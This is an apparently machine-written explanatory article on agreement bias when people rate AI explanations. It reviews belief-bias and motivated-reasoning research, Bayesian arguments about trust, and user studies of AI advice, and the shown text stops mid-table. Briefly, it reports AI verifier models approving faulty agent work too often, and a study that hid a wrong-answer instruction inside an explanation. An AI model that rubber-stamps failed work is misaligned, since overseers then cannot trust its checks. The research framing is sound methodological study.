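# Controlling for agreement bias when people evaluate AI explanations

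## What a rating of an explanation can measure

Many AI systems give reasons along with their answers. For example, a chatbot may justify its advice in a short paragraph, and a program that sorts product reviews may highlight the words that counted most. Researchers often evaluate such explanations by asking people to rate them, for instance on a scale from 1 to 7. But people may rate an explanation highly just because they agree with the answer. Controlling for agreement bias means designing or analysing a study so that agreement with the answer is not mistaken for quality in the explanation.

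A parent asks a chatbot whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for the children. The chatbot advises turning the promotion down because being around is how a parent cares for children, and because saying no now leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later. (The dilemma and both reasons are adapted from *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* by Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026.) The parent is then asked how good the explanation was. The parent can accept or reject the advice and, separately, the reasons, which makes four combinations.

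| | Finds the reasons good | Finds the reasons poor |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the advice** | Wants to decline, and for much the same reasons | Wants to decline because the new manager is a bully, and doubts that a bigger offer will ever come |
| **Rejects the advice** | Grants both points, but the family is in debt and needs the raise | Thinks the children are old enough not to mind, and that the firm never asks twice |

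If the two parents answered the on-screen question literally, the one avoiding the manager would give a low score and the one in debt would give a fairly high one. Agreement bias raises the first score and lowers the second.

Mixed cases, in which a person agrees with the reasons but not the advice or the reverse, are plausible. For each of eight everyday dilemmas, Park and colleagues wrote four replies, one for each combination of two possible decisions and two values that could justify either decision. They then had 121 participants choose which of three AI advisors they would rather ask. Participants chose the advisor that argued from their own values to the opposite decision 40% of the time, the advisor that matched both their values and their decision 31% of the time, and the advisor that matched only their decision 29% of the time. Choosing an advisor is different from rating an explanation,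 so these percentages don't show how anyone would have rated the replies. But they make it hard to believe that people's view of the reasons simply follows their view of the advice.

### Recommendation, explanation and agreement

A *recommendation* is the option, answer or verdict the AI system puts forward, such as "turn it down" or "this review is negative". An *explanation* is whatever the system shows as grounds for its recommendation, such as written reasons, highlighted words or feature weights (numbers for how much each input counted). *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter definition, in which an explanation presents a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms people can understand. The looser definition is safer for ratings, because the parent's two reasons may have little to do with how the chatbot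 arrived at its advice.

The *initial judgment* is the participant's own answer, which researchers record before they show the recommendation. *Agreement* is a match between the recommendation and that initial judgment. Studies use the term differently. Park and colleagues inferred which decision participants favoured from a questionnaire about values, without asking them what they would do. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), Nourani, Roy and colleagues use agreement to mean agreement after people see the explanation, and explanations that misrepresented a video-recognition system lowered it. Because the explanation affects this kind of agreement, it can't serve as a record of what people thought beforehand. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that, even on common-sense questions, people changed their ratings of how plausible an answer was when they read model-written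 arguments for or against it.

*Agreement bias*, then, is the part of an explanation's rating that comes from agreeing or disagreeing with the recommendation rather than from the explanation's merits. Good advice is often easier to defend than bad advice, so people who agree may give higher scores partly because they have read better reasons. A gap between the scores of people who agree and people who disagree is therefore a reason to suspect bias, but it does not prove it. Psychologists study a similar effect called belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is. A rating also does not record whether the parent declines the promotion or changes their mind because of the reasons.

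Survey researchers sometimes also use "agreement bias" to mean acquiescence, which *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes as a tendency to choose the "agree" side of a scale whatever the item says. Someone with this tendency will endorse "this explanation is satisfying" whether or not they want the promotion. The standard remedy is to word half the items so that agreeing lowers the score, though *Measuring single constructs by single items* warns that this is unlikely to remove the problem completely.

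Mixing positively and negatively worded items roughly cancels out acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, but it does nothing about agreement bias. Given the item "this explanation contains irrelevant details", a yes-sayer ticks "agree", which offsets their agreement with the positive items. A parent who was pleased with the advice ticks "disagree", and so favours the explanation on both kinds of item. The first draft of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues set out in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), had a similar item, the only one of nine worded in reverse. Hoffman and colleagues dropped it after many of the experts who reviewed the draft found it confusing. The eight items in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), a later study that used the scale, are all worded in the same direction, so the scale is also open to acquiescence.

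The other use of "agreement bias" comes from *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025), where it means AI models' tendency to approve faulty work too often. The models checked whether software agents had carried out tasks such as putting the cheapest opaque phone case in a shopping cart, and in some set-ups they caught only about half of the failures. That setting has no equivalent of a person's initial judgment.

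### Why researchers collect these ratings

One purpose of rating explanations is to choose between explanation methods. Several methods can explain the same output, and the model's accuracy can't be used to rank them. Human testing is fairly rare. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method and found that one in five tested it with users, while one in three offered only illustrative examples. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) covered a much broader set of explainable-AI papers and found human testing in about 0.7% of them. Many of those evaluations were crude, with questions such as "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" That wording doesn't tell participants to set aside their opinion of the recommendation.

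Ratings are also used as evidence that people understand a system. Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand, which can differ from how well they actually do. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) reports a study with 200 people and a program that classifies the sentiment of text. Adding explanations changed how predictable the program seemed to them but not how often they predicted its output correctly.

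Hoffman and colleagues tested their scale by having eight volunteers rate good and deliberately bad explanations of things like how cruise control works and how computers predict hurricanes. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference, but only marginally significant with so few raters. Hardly anyone has a stake in how cruise control works, though, and these explanations came with no recommendation to agree or disagree with. A scale could therefore pass this test easily and still give misleading ratings in the promotion example.

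The third use is training a model. Developers ask people which of two outputs they prefer, fit a second model to predict those preferences, and use its predictions as the reward when they train the first. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, did this with 18,891 preferences between explanations, for a task in which people had to tell human-written posts from AI rewrites. They also trained a competing system on data about which explanations had led people to correct decisions.

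Readers of the decision-trained explanations were right 63.8% of the time. Accuracy was at most 55.2% with the comparison methods, which included preference training, and 50.2% with no explanation. We can't simply attribute the comparison methods' lower accuracy to agreement bias, because the explanations listed features to look for and gave no explicit verdict. The result does show that training on what people prefer can produce explanations that help them little. If people prefer an explanation partly because they agree with the recommendation, training on their preferences will reward that agreement too.

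### How agreement distorts a comparison

Suppose that two explanation methods, A and B, are equally good. People give either one 5 out of 7 when they agree with the recommendation and 3 when they do not. In the study, method A happened to accompany recommendations that 80% of participants agreed with, and method B ones that 50% agreed with. The averages are:

- Method A: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6
- Method B: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.0

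A looks 0.6 points better, although the two are equally good. This false lead is the gap between the scores of people who agree and people who disagree (2 points) multiplied by the difference in agreement rates (0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3). If either is zero, the lead disappears.

Recruiting more participants would not remove the distortion, only make the estimate of the 0.6-point difference more precise, and it might make a meaningless difference statistically significant. The distortion can also hide a real advantage. If B were half a point better, so that people gave it 5.5 when they agreed with the recommendation and 3.5 when they did not, its average would be 4.5, still below A's. Equalising the agreement rates would make the comparison between A and B fair, but their averages would still depend on how often people agreed with the recommendations. Comparing those averages with scores from a study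 with more contentious recommendations would therefore be misleading.

Unequal agreement rates arise easily. Researchers may try one method on easier cases, or attach it to a more accurate model.

Something similar has happened with real methods, though in a different kind of test. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, gave people a question and a passage and asked them to predict which answer a language model would pick. Highlighting showed the words that mattered most to the model, according to one of two methods, "gradients" and "integrated gradients". With a good model, whose answers mostly matched what a person would say, participants predicted correctly 84% of the time with integrated gradients and 79% with gradients. González and colleagues then used a model they had trained to select the first place in the passage where the last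 word of the question occurs. Participants couldn't use common sense to predict this model's answers, and they did worse with integrated gradients (58%) than with gradients (69%).

These scores measure how well participants predicted the model's answers, not how they rated explanations. Prior beliefs helped participants guess the good model's answers but did not raise their opinion of an explanation, so the study differs from the 4.6 against 4.0 example. Still, which method looked better depended on how closely the model's answers matched what people already believed, which threatens a comparison of methods in the same way.

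### Clarity, truth and faithfulness

Even if a study removed agreement bias completely, its ratings would still mix several things. One is clarity, or how easy the reasons are to follow. Another is truth. For example, the chatbot's second reason is false if the parent's firm never repeats an offer. A third is *support*, or how strongly the reasons would favour the recommendation if they were true. Nauta and colleagues break explanation quality into twelve properties, and researchers can't tell from a single rating of 1 to 7 which of them a participant had in mind.

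A rating also depends on who gives it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which a layperson may find convincing while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning.

Ratings can also fail to reflect whether an explanation is useful in practice. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), explanations that people could act on improved their performance, but their survey answers did not distinguish these from empty explanations or from no explanation. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) compared ways of explaining what goal an AI agent was pursuing. The method with the second-highest user accuracy received the lowest ratings in every category.

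Ratings are least able to measure *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The chatbot may have advised against the promotion because the parent's wording suggested that answer, in which case the sentence about caring for children played no part. The parent can't tell whether this happened. More generally, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to check an explanation against it would not need the explanation. They conclude that human judgment measures plausibility and should have no role in testing faithfulness.

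Better decisions don't show that an explanation is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had relied on. An accurate explanation can also get a low rating. As Nauta and colleagues point out, a model trained on flawed data can learn nonsensical patterns. An explanation that shows these patterns accurately will look wrong, and participants who mark it down are reacting to a fault in the model.

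Explanations that a language model writes for its own answers are especially hard to evaluate. Herrewijnen and colleagues call them highly plausible and questionably faithful, and suggest that people may more readily accept those that fit their existing beliefs. Controlling for agreement addresses this bias, but at best it gives a more accurate measure of plausibility. Evidence about faithfulness has to come from experiments on the model, such as deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that even these experiments are unreliable with current language models, because a model may still predict the same sentiment after every word that carried sentiment is deleted.

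## Why people judge an argument by its conclusion, and when that is reasonable

Psychologists studied how agreement affects people's judgement of arguments long before anyone rated AI explanations. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, cite experiments going back to 1928. Most of this research uses short arguments written by people, on subjects such as smoking, gun control and the death penalty. Psychologists have proposed several accounts of why people favour arguments they agree with. Some also argue that it can be sensible to mark down an argument because its conclusion seems wrong. This matters for studies in which people rate AI explanations, because only the unreasonable part of the effect counts as agreement bias.

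### Belief bias

To test for belief bias, Evans, Barston and Pollard used arguments like this one:

- Nothing addictive is inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some cigarettes are not addictive.

The conclusion is hard to believe, but the argument is valid, which means that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If nothing addictive is cheap, then the cheap cigarettes can't be addictive. The conclusion "some addictive things are not cigarettes" doesn't follow from the same premises, even though everyone knows it is true. The premises allow for the possibility that expensive cigarettes are the only addictive things in the world.

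Evans and colleagues gave 24 students four such problems each, on different topics, and put each one inside a passage of about 80 words that read like a news article. They told the students to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. The students accepted the conclusions at these rates:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
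|---|---|---|
| **Valid argument** | 92% | 46% |
| **Invalid argument** | 92% | 8% |

The students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief pointed to the same answer, and 27% of the time when the two conflicted. Logic affected their answers only when the conclusion was unbelievable. The experiment was small, but Evans and colleagues found the same general pattern in two more.

The students' belief bias is hard to defend as reasonable, because they had been told to assume the premises were true and few can have cared much whether all addictive things are cigarettes. Evans and colleagues also asked them to explain their answers. Some explanations looked like justifications for a decision the student had already made. Other students seemed to reason from the premises to the conclusion, and they showed much less belief bias, but still some. Participants' reports that they ignored their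 own opinions in a rating study are therefore weak evidence that they did.

AI explanations are rarely strict proofs, so these percentages don't apply to them directly. Researchers use signal detection theory to study whether believable conclusions make people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones or just more willing to accept both, and they disagree about the answer.

### Selective scrutiny

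*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* (Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, 1992) describes two possible reasons why logic would matter only for unbelievable conclusions. People may look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable, which psychologists call selective scrutiny. Or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily.

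In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) tested a version of selective scrutiny on everyday arguments. They proposed that reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the argument conflicts with those beliefs, people search their memory for material against it, and what they find lowers their opinion of the argument. If the argument fits their beliefs, they mostly take it at face value.

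In the first experiment, students at the University of Michigan stated their opinions on a range of issues. Four to six weeks later, 54 of them rated 14 arguments, one on each side of seven issues such as abortion, adoption by gay couples and the death penalty. Each argument had a single premise. The premise of one argument against the death penalty was that innocent people might die, and the premise of its counterpart was that an executed murderer can't commit another crime. Edwards and Smith told the students to rate how well the conclusion followed from the premise, whether or not they thought the conclusion was true.

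On five of the seven issues, students with a clear opinion spent significantly longer reading the argument they disagreed with and rated it about half as strong as the one they agreed with. The exceptions were the death penalty for murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers, which Edwards and Smith suggest were less familiar. Ratings from students with moderate views also leaned towards their own side on all 14 arguments, although most of those correlations were too weak to be statistically significant.

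After the ratings, the students saw one conclusion from each issue and had three minutes to write down whatever came to mind. They tended to write more when they disagreed, and much of the extra material was hostile. On five issues, students who disagreed with a conclusion wrote at least twice as many points against it as for it. The difference in how much they wrote counts against the simpler theory that people just have more arguments for their own side stored in memory. Under that theory, they should write about the same amount either way.

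The students listed their thoughts after rating the arguments, and in response to the conclusions alone, so the lists don't show what they were thinking as they rated. Edwards and Smith measured reading times before the ratings, but they did not measure familiarity, and people may also read familiar arguments faster.

In response to the conclusion that gay and lesbian couples should not be allowed to adopt, one student wrote that such couples could provide as much care as heterosexual couples. That is a reason to reject the conclusion whatever premise comes before it. If objections like this lower the rating, the rating partly measures what participants think of the conclusion, even when they believe they are examining the argument.

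In a rating study, people who disagree with a recommendation would therefore notice faults in the explanation that people who agree overlook. They would also rate the explanation lower because of some objections unrelated to the reasons it gives.

### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is one explanation for selective scrutiny. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, argue that people who reason about politics want both to reach a correct conclusion and to defend the one they already hold. Political topics arouse feelings before people have had time to think, and those feelings encourage them to defend their existing view. In Taber and Lodge's view, people try to be fair and often fail, rather than deliberately deceiving themselves.

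Taber and Lodge ran two studies, with 126 and 136 students. Each student rated four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. The researchers took the arguments from real campaign groups and parties and edited them to be similar in length and complexity. They asked students to set their feelings aside and, to encourage even-handedness, told them they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

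The students still favoured their own side. The difference between their ratings of arguments for and against shifted by 33% to 47% of its possible range from one end of the attitude scale to the other, depending on the study and the issue. The bias was generally largest among students who knew a lot about politics or felt strongly about the issue. These students took 4 to 7 seconds longer over arguments they disagreed with, an increase of 25% to 50%. Across all students, the difference was only a second or two and not quite statistically significant. In the second study, students also listed their thoughts about four of the arguments. They listed more thoughts about arguments they disagreed with, and nearly all of those thoughts were critical.

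Taber and Lodge suggest that knowledge gives participants more to argue back with, so the most knowledgeable participants may not give the most trustworthy ratings. Recruiting experts to rate AI explanations could therefore make agreement bias worse on questions where the experts have firm opinions, although nobody in these two studies rated advice in their own profession.

These results don't separate wanting a conclusion to be true from believing it is, because a supporter of gun control usually does both. Edwards and Smith describe two earlier experiments that come closer to separating the two. In one, by Kunda, participants read arguments linking caffeine to a disease that supposedly affected only women. Women found the arguments weaker than men did, though presumably neither group knew much about the subject. In the other, Ditto and Lopez gave people a fake medical test. Those who got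 a bad result rated the test as less accurate and waited about 30 seconds longer before deciding it had finished.

So wishes can affect judgment without a firm prior belief, and the cigarette problems suggest that beliefs can affect it without a strong wish. People often have both about climate change. On that topic, *Reasoning about climate change* (2023) reports no evidence that uniquely favoured the motivated-reasoning account, and partial support for the account that people judge an argument by how well it fits their existing beliefs.

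If belief alone can bias ratings, researchers can't avoid the problem by choosing questions that nobody cares about. Someone judging whether a stranger's film review is negative could still favour explanations for the answer they already had in mind. Such questions would be enough only if the bias came entirely from wishes, like those of the parent who hopes to hear "turn the promotion down".

### How large the effect is for everyday arguments

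In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025) varied the quality of arguments and measured people's beliefs in the same experiments to compare their effects on how people rated the arguments. Participants rated how true they found eight political claims, such as "abortion should be legal", and rated the quality of one argument about each.

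The first two experiments used both good and bad arguments. According to *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), a news report on the research, the good arguments offered statistics or a causal explanation, such as how emissions from heating and cars warm the planet. The bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. The researchers first had 49 other people compare the arguments side by side to check that the good ones seemed better.

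Participants in the first experiment rated the good arguments higher, but agreement affected their ratings more. Hedrih puts the effect of agreement at roughly three times that of quality. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) gives a ratio of about 2.5 for an earlier preprint version of the work.

In the second experiment, half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, because asking for their opinion first might suggest that it is relevant to the rating and so create the effect. The results were much the same in either order. This suggests that researchers can record an initial judgment without creating the effect, although beliefs that people state after reading an argument may already reflect its influence.

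For the third experiment, Deans-Browne and Singmann recruited nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and used two kinds of bad argument. Appeals to authority relied on a well-known figure's endorsement. Inconsistent arguments gave evidence for the conclusion, then against it, then for it again. Participants rated good arguments highest, inconsistent ones next and appeals to authority lowest.

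The inconsistent arguments also allowed a more direct test, because the left-leaning and right-leaning versions for each topic contained nearly the same sentences in a different order and ended in opposite conclusions. According to Hedrih, both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own leaning. The sentences can't explain this difference between the groups, since both read essentially the same ones.

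This is strong evidence that the conclusion affects the rating, but it doesn't prove that the participants were unreasonable. Switching the conclusion also changes which sentences support it. If someone accepts the sentences in favour of legal abortion and thinks the ones against it are false, then given those beliefs, the text does make a better case for legal abortion than against it.

Two conference papers by overlapping teams give more exact figures for the effects of belief and argument quality. Deans-Browne and colleagues asked 152 people to rate good, inconsistent and authority-based arguments on a six-point scale. Going from complete disagreement to complete agreement raised a rating by 1.95 points, while replacing an appeal to authority with a good argument raised it by 1.45. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent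 Arguments*, had 112 people rate only good and inconsistent arguments. In that study, belief changed ratings by 1.2 points and quality changed them by 0.68.

The effect of belief is thus about 1.3 times the effect of argument quality in one paper, 1.8 times in another and up to 3 times in the press report. There is no reason to expect a fixed ratio, because the effect of belief spans the whole belief scale, whereas the effect of quality depends on how bad the researchers made the bad arguments. Worse arguments would have lowered the ratio. The safer conclusion, given in Deans-Browne and Singmann's abstract, is that belief matters at least as much as quality.

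Neither conference paper found that belief changed the gap between good and bad arguments. Agreement seemed to add about the same amount to both, as in the earlier example of methods A and B, where it added two points whichever method people saw. In the cigarette problems, by contrast, agreement completely hid the difference between good and bad arguments.

Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues then tested a possible cause. When people agree with an argument, it might remind them of related knowledge, which they then mistake for part of the argument. If so, they should falsely remember the argument including statements they agree with. In a surprise memory test, participants' beliefs did not affect memory consistently enough to explain the ratings.

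### The case for discounting

When someone says that the Earth is flat, listeners have a reason to doubt the speaker as well as the claim. Several philosophers and psychologists think that much of what looks like bias is reasoning from how plausible a claim is to how reliable its source is.

The simplest reason is that checking an argument takes effort. Edwards and Smith, who credit this idea to the philosopher Patrick Maher, point out that it makes sense to put in the effort where a mistake is likely, and an argument for an improbable conclusion is more likely to contain one. Scientists similarly look for errors in an experiment when it fails to show a well-established effect, but not when it succeeds. Edwards and Smith cite Koehler's 1993 paper on how prior beliefs influence scientists' judgments of evidence.

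If this is right, longer reading times and more objections are not irrational in themselves. But it only justifies looking harder for flaws, not lowering the rating when none are found or counting the same objection twice. In Edwards and Smith's second experiment, with 85 students who knew similar amounts about the death penalty, those with strong feelings tended to write more objections to an argument they disagreed with. More of these objections repeated a point they had already made, which is something like counting an objection twice.

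A second version concerns trust. It has four premises:

1. Before seeing the recommendation, the reader has good grounds for thinking that one option is more likely to be right.
2. Reliable advisers recommend the right option more often than unreliable ones.
3. The reader is unsure how reliable this adviser is.
4. The explanation includes claims that the reader can't check.

The first three premises imply that an unexpected recommendation is evidence against the adviser. All four together imply that a reader who disagrees with the recommendation should also be more doubtful about what the adviser says to support it.

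A small calculation shows how this works. It uses a model by Bovens and Hartmann, which Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, describe. Suppose that there are two options. A reliable adviser always recommends the right one, an unreliable adviser picks at random, and the reader considers both kinds of adviser equally likely. Let *p* be the probability that the reader gave the recommended option before hearing the advice. A reliable adviser would recommend that option with probability *p*, and an unreliable one with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the adviser is reliable is now:

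0.5*p* / (0.5*p* + 0.5 × 0.5) = *p* / (*p* + 0.5)

- A reader who gave the option a 20% chance should now put reliability at 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29.
- A reader who gave it an 80% chance should put reliability at 0.8 / 1.3 = 0.62.

Both readers started at 0.5 and saw the same recommendation, and neither has made a mistake. The sceptical reader should still move towards the advice. The chance that the recommended option is right rises from 20% to 43% for the sceptical reader and from 80% to 92% for the other.

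The difference in trust also affects how much each reader should believe the claims in the explanation. Suppose the adviser makes a claim that both readers would have given a 50% chance of being true, and that reliable advisers make only true claims while unreliable ones are right half the time. If we ignore any link between this claim and the right choice, the first reader should now believe it with probability 0.64 and the second with probability 0.81. If readers rate the explanation partly on whether its claims are true, the second reader should rate it higher.

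### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is doubtful for many of the topics in these experiments. Edwards and Smith question whether people usually form their opinions on abortion or gay rights by a rational process, and a prejudice is not a good reason to distrust an adviser. Taber and Lodge say that an opinion someone has thought about for years may deserve more trust than a message from a political opponent, but that a person who interprets all new information to fit an opinion can no longer learn from it. The premise is more plausible in the promotion example, because a parent who knows that the new manager is a bully has relevant evidence that the chatbot lacks.

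The third premise matters because a recommendation should change a reader's trust less when the reader already knows the adviser well. If both readers had started out 95% sure that the adviser was reliable, the same recommendation would have lowered one reader's confidence to 88% and raised the other's to 97%, a gap of 9 percentage points instead of 33. A large gap between the ratings of people who agree and people who disagree is therefore harder to justify when participants can see a long record of the system's performance.

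People seem to judge sources by what they say, though the evidence is mixed. Collins and colleagues asked 131 people to rate the reliability of fictional speakers from 0 to 10, before and after each speaker made a claim. Expected claims, such as that drinking plenty of fluids is good for a severe cough, raised the ratings by about 0.45 points. Unexpected claims, such as that Valium is one of the best remedies, lowered them by 1.12. When the study was repeated with 79 people, expected claims again raised the ratings, but the result for unexpected claims was inconclusive.

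In another experiment, 416 participants heard a speaker make an expected or unexpected claim, with no mention of reliability, and then rated a different claim by the same speaker. They found the second claim more convincing when the first was expected, by 0.64 points out of 10. Similarly, when participants rate a series of explanations from one AI system, an early recommendation they disagree with may lower their ratings of later explanations, even for recommendations they agree with.

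### Where the case stops

Trust has no obvious bearing on whether reasons support a conclusion, because judging support means taking the reasons as true, however honest or competent the adviser is. The cigarette argument is valid whether it comes from a doctor or a tobacco company. Collins and colleagues similarly say that the source has no obvious relevance when an argument is deductively valid or when the reader can check all the facts. They add that most real arguments fall between these cases and those where the reader has to take someone's word for everything.

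Bayes' rule also separates how strongly a fact supports a conclusion from how likely the reader already thought the conclusion was. Suppose both readers accept a fact that is twice as likely to be true if declining the promotion is right as if it is wrong. The reader who started at 20% should move to 33%, and the one who started at 80% should move to 89%. They still disagree about what to do, but the fact has doubled the odds for both, so they should rate its strength the same.

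If the question is how *convincing* the explanation was, however, the readers may reasonably answer differently, because one is now much surer of the recommendation than the other. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues cite a Bayesian model by Hahn and Oaksford in which prior beliefs should have a sizeable effect on how good an argument seems. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, likewise argue that theories of reasoning based on probability have no need for a sharp contrast between logic and belief. Whether an effect of agreement is a bias therefore depends on what the researchers asked:

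| What participants judge | Can disagreement justify a lower answer? |
|---|---|
| How much they trust the AI system | Yes, if they are unsure how reliable it is |
| Whether claims they can't check are true | Yes, because they are relying on the system |
| How sure they now are of the recommendation | Yes, because they started out less sure |
| How strongly the reasons, if true, favour the recommendation | Not by itself |

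The entry in the last row is "not by itself" because the knowledge that makes someone disagree can also weaken a reason. A parent may think that the children are old enough not to mind long working hours. This makes the promotion more attractive and "being around is how a parent cares for children" a weaker reason to decline. Knowing the children leads the parent both to disagree with the recommendation and to give the reason a low score, but the disagreement does not cause the low score.

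By this standard, the cigarette problems are the clearest case of bias. The students had to assume the premises and could tell without outside knowledge whether the conclusion followed. Edwards and Smith also asked how well the conclusion followed, so distrust doesn't justify the difference in their students' ratings either. But a supporter of the death penalty may honestly think that a small risk of killing innocent people is a weak reason to abolish it, which makes some of the difference legitimate. Ratings of an argument's general "quality" are the most ambiguous, since participants may take truth and trustworthiness into account unless the researchers rule that out.

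### What a study should control for

A study of AI explanations needs to measure whether participants already agreed with the recommendation, how sure they were, and how much they cared. If the AI recommends declining a promotion, someone who leans slightly towards declining and someone who dreads the new job both agree with it, but the experiments on political arguments suggest that the second person will usually be more biased. The study also needs to measure relevant knowledge. If the people who disagree know more about the case, removing every difference between their evaluations and those of the people who agree would discard some well-founded criticism.

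Researchers comparing explanations should keep participants' trust in the system as equal as possible across them. Participants who have just rejected several recommendations explained by one method may reasonably distrust that method's next explanation. Giving everyone the same information about the system's accuracy would narrow the differences in trust, and varying the order of the cases would stop early disagreements from always affecting the same explanations.

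Researchers should decide which judgment they want and ask for it separately. To measure support, they can ask participants to assume the stated facts are true and rate how strongly those facts favour the recommendation. This removes the most defensible reason for marking down an unwelcome recommendation, but it doesn't remove the bias. Edwards and Smith explicitly told students to rate the inference and ignore whether the conclusion was true, but on five of seven issues the students still rated arguments against their own view about half as strong as arguments for it.

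## What studies of AI systems show about agreement and ratings

The experiments on syllogisms and political issues used arguments written by people. A direct test with an AI system would record each participant's initial judgment, show everyone the same recommendation and explanation, and then compare the ratings of people who agreed with the recommendation and people who did not. The closest studies instead measured how much people trusted the system, how long they spent considering its advice, whether they followed it, or which style of explanation they preferred.

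Agreement clearly affects several of these measures. But people who disagree with an AI system can have good reason to trust it less, so their lower trust is only indirect evidence that they would also rate its explanation unfairly low.

### Time spent on explanations

People may look less closely at an explanation when they already agree with the recommendation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people online to predict whether each of 15 university students would finish their degree or drop out. Participants saw the student's grades, family background and tuition debts, made an initial choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and chose again. The AI was right about 11 students, but participants weren't told whether they or the AI had been right.

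The analysis covers 283 people in four groups. One group saw only the AI's suggestion. The others also saw how much each fact about the student had counted towards the suggestion, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or a written description. The researchers had planned to study trust, but changed their focus when they noticed how little time many participants spent on the explanations.

Participants took 46% less time over their second choice when the AI agreed with their first (95% confidence interval 38% to 52%). Agreement saved about the same proportion of time in the group that saw no explanation. Those participants had only the suggestion to read, so although the saving looks like selective scrutiny, part of it must come from not having to decide whether to switch.

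Agreeing with the AI saved people more seconds when they had more to read. By the statistical model's estimates, participants who disagreed with the AI took about 4 seconds with no explanation and 16 with a written one, while those who agreed took about 2 and 9. The extra 5 seconds or so saved with a written explanation may be time people didn't spend reading it, though weighing an explanation against your own view also takes time.

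Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to pick the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the instruction, and the researchers conclude that most people had not read the explanation in detail. But some may have noticed the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. This was the easiest of the 15 cases, and the AI and every participant had already picked the right answer, so the result can't show whether disagreeing with the AI would have made people read more carefully.

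When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. Spillner and colleagues describe them as 4.9 times as likely to switch with a bar chart as with no explanation, and 6.5 times as likely with a written one. These figures are actually odds ratios. The odds are the probability of switching divided by the probability of not switching, and they can grow much faster than the probability itself. For participants with no experience of AI, the model implies roughly these probabilities:

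| Explanation | Odds of switching, compared with no explanation (95% interval) | Approximate probability of switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 36% |
| Highlighting | 1.5 (0.6 to 3.4) | 46% |
| Bar chart | 4.9 (1.2 to 20.7) | 74% |
| Written description | 6.5 (2.0 to 21.7) | 79% |

A written explanation made switching about twice as likely, but the intervals are wide, so this estimate is uncertain. Among people with experience of AI, the odds ratio for written explanations was only about 1.8.

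Spending longer on an explanation did not always help people spot bad advice. Across all four groups, participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. But among people with no experience of AI who saw a written explanation, those rates were 77% and 73%. These explanations seem to have persuaded most of the readers who disagreed, which is hard to reconcile with selective scrutiny. Participants did not rate the explanations, so we don't know whether those who kept their first choice thought the explanations were poor.

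### Advice that confirms or contradicts by design

In the dropout study, the AI and the person disagreed because one of them was wrong, so disagreement was tied to error. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by controlling whether the AI agreed. Its 81 participants read descriptions of patients' symptoms, chose one of three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a voice recommend a diagnosis and relate it to the symptoms in two or three sentences. The researchers scripted a recommendation for every option, so the AI could confirm a participant's choice in four cases and contradict it in another four, whatever the participant chose.

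| | AI confirmed the diagnosis | AI contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant changed diagnosis** | 1.2% of trials | 45.7% of trials |
| **Average change in confidence** | +0.96 points | −0.09 points |
| **Estimated time to decide** | 2.6 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

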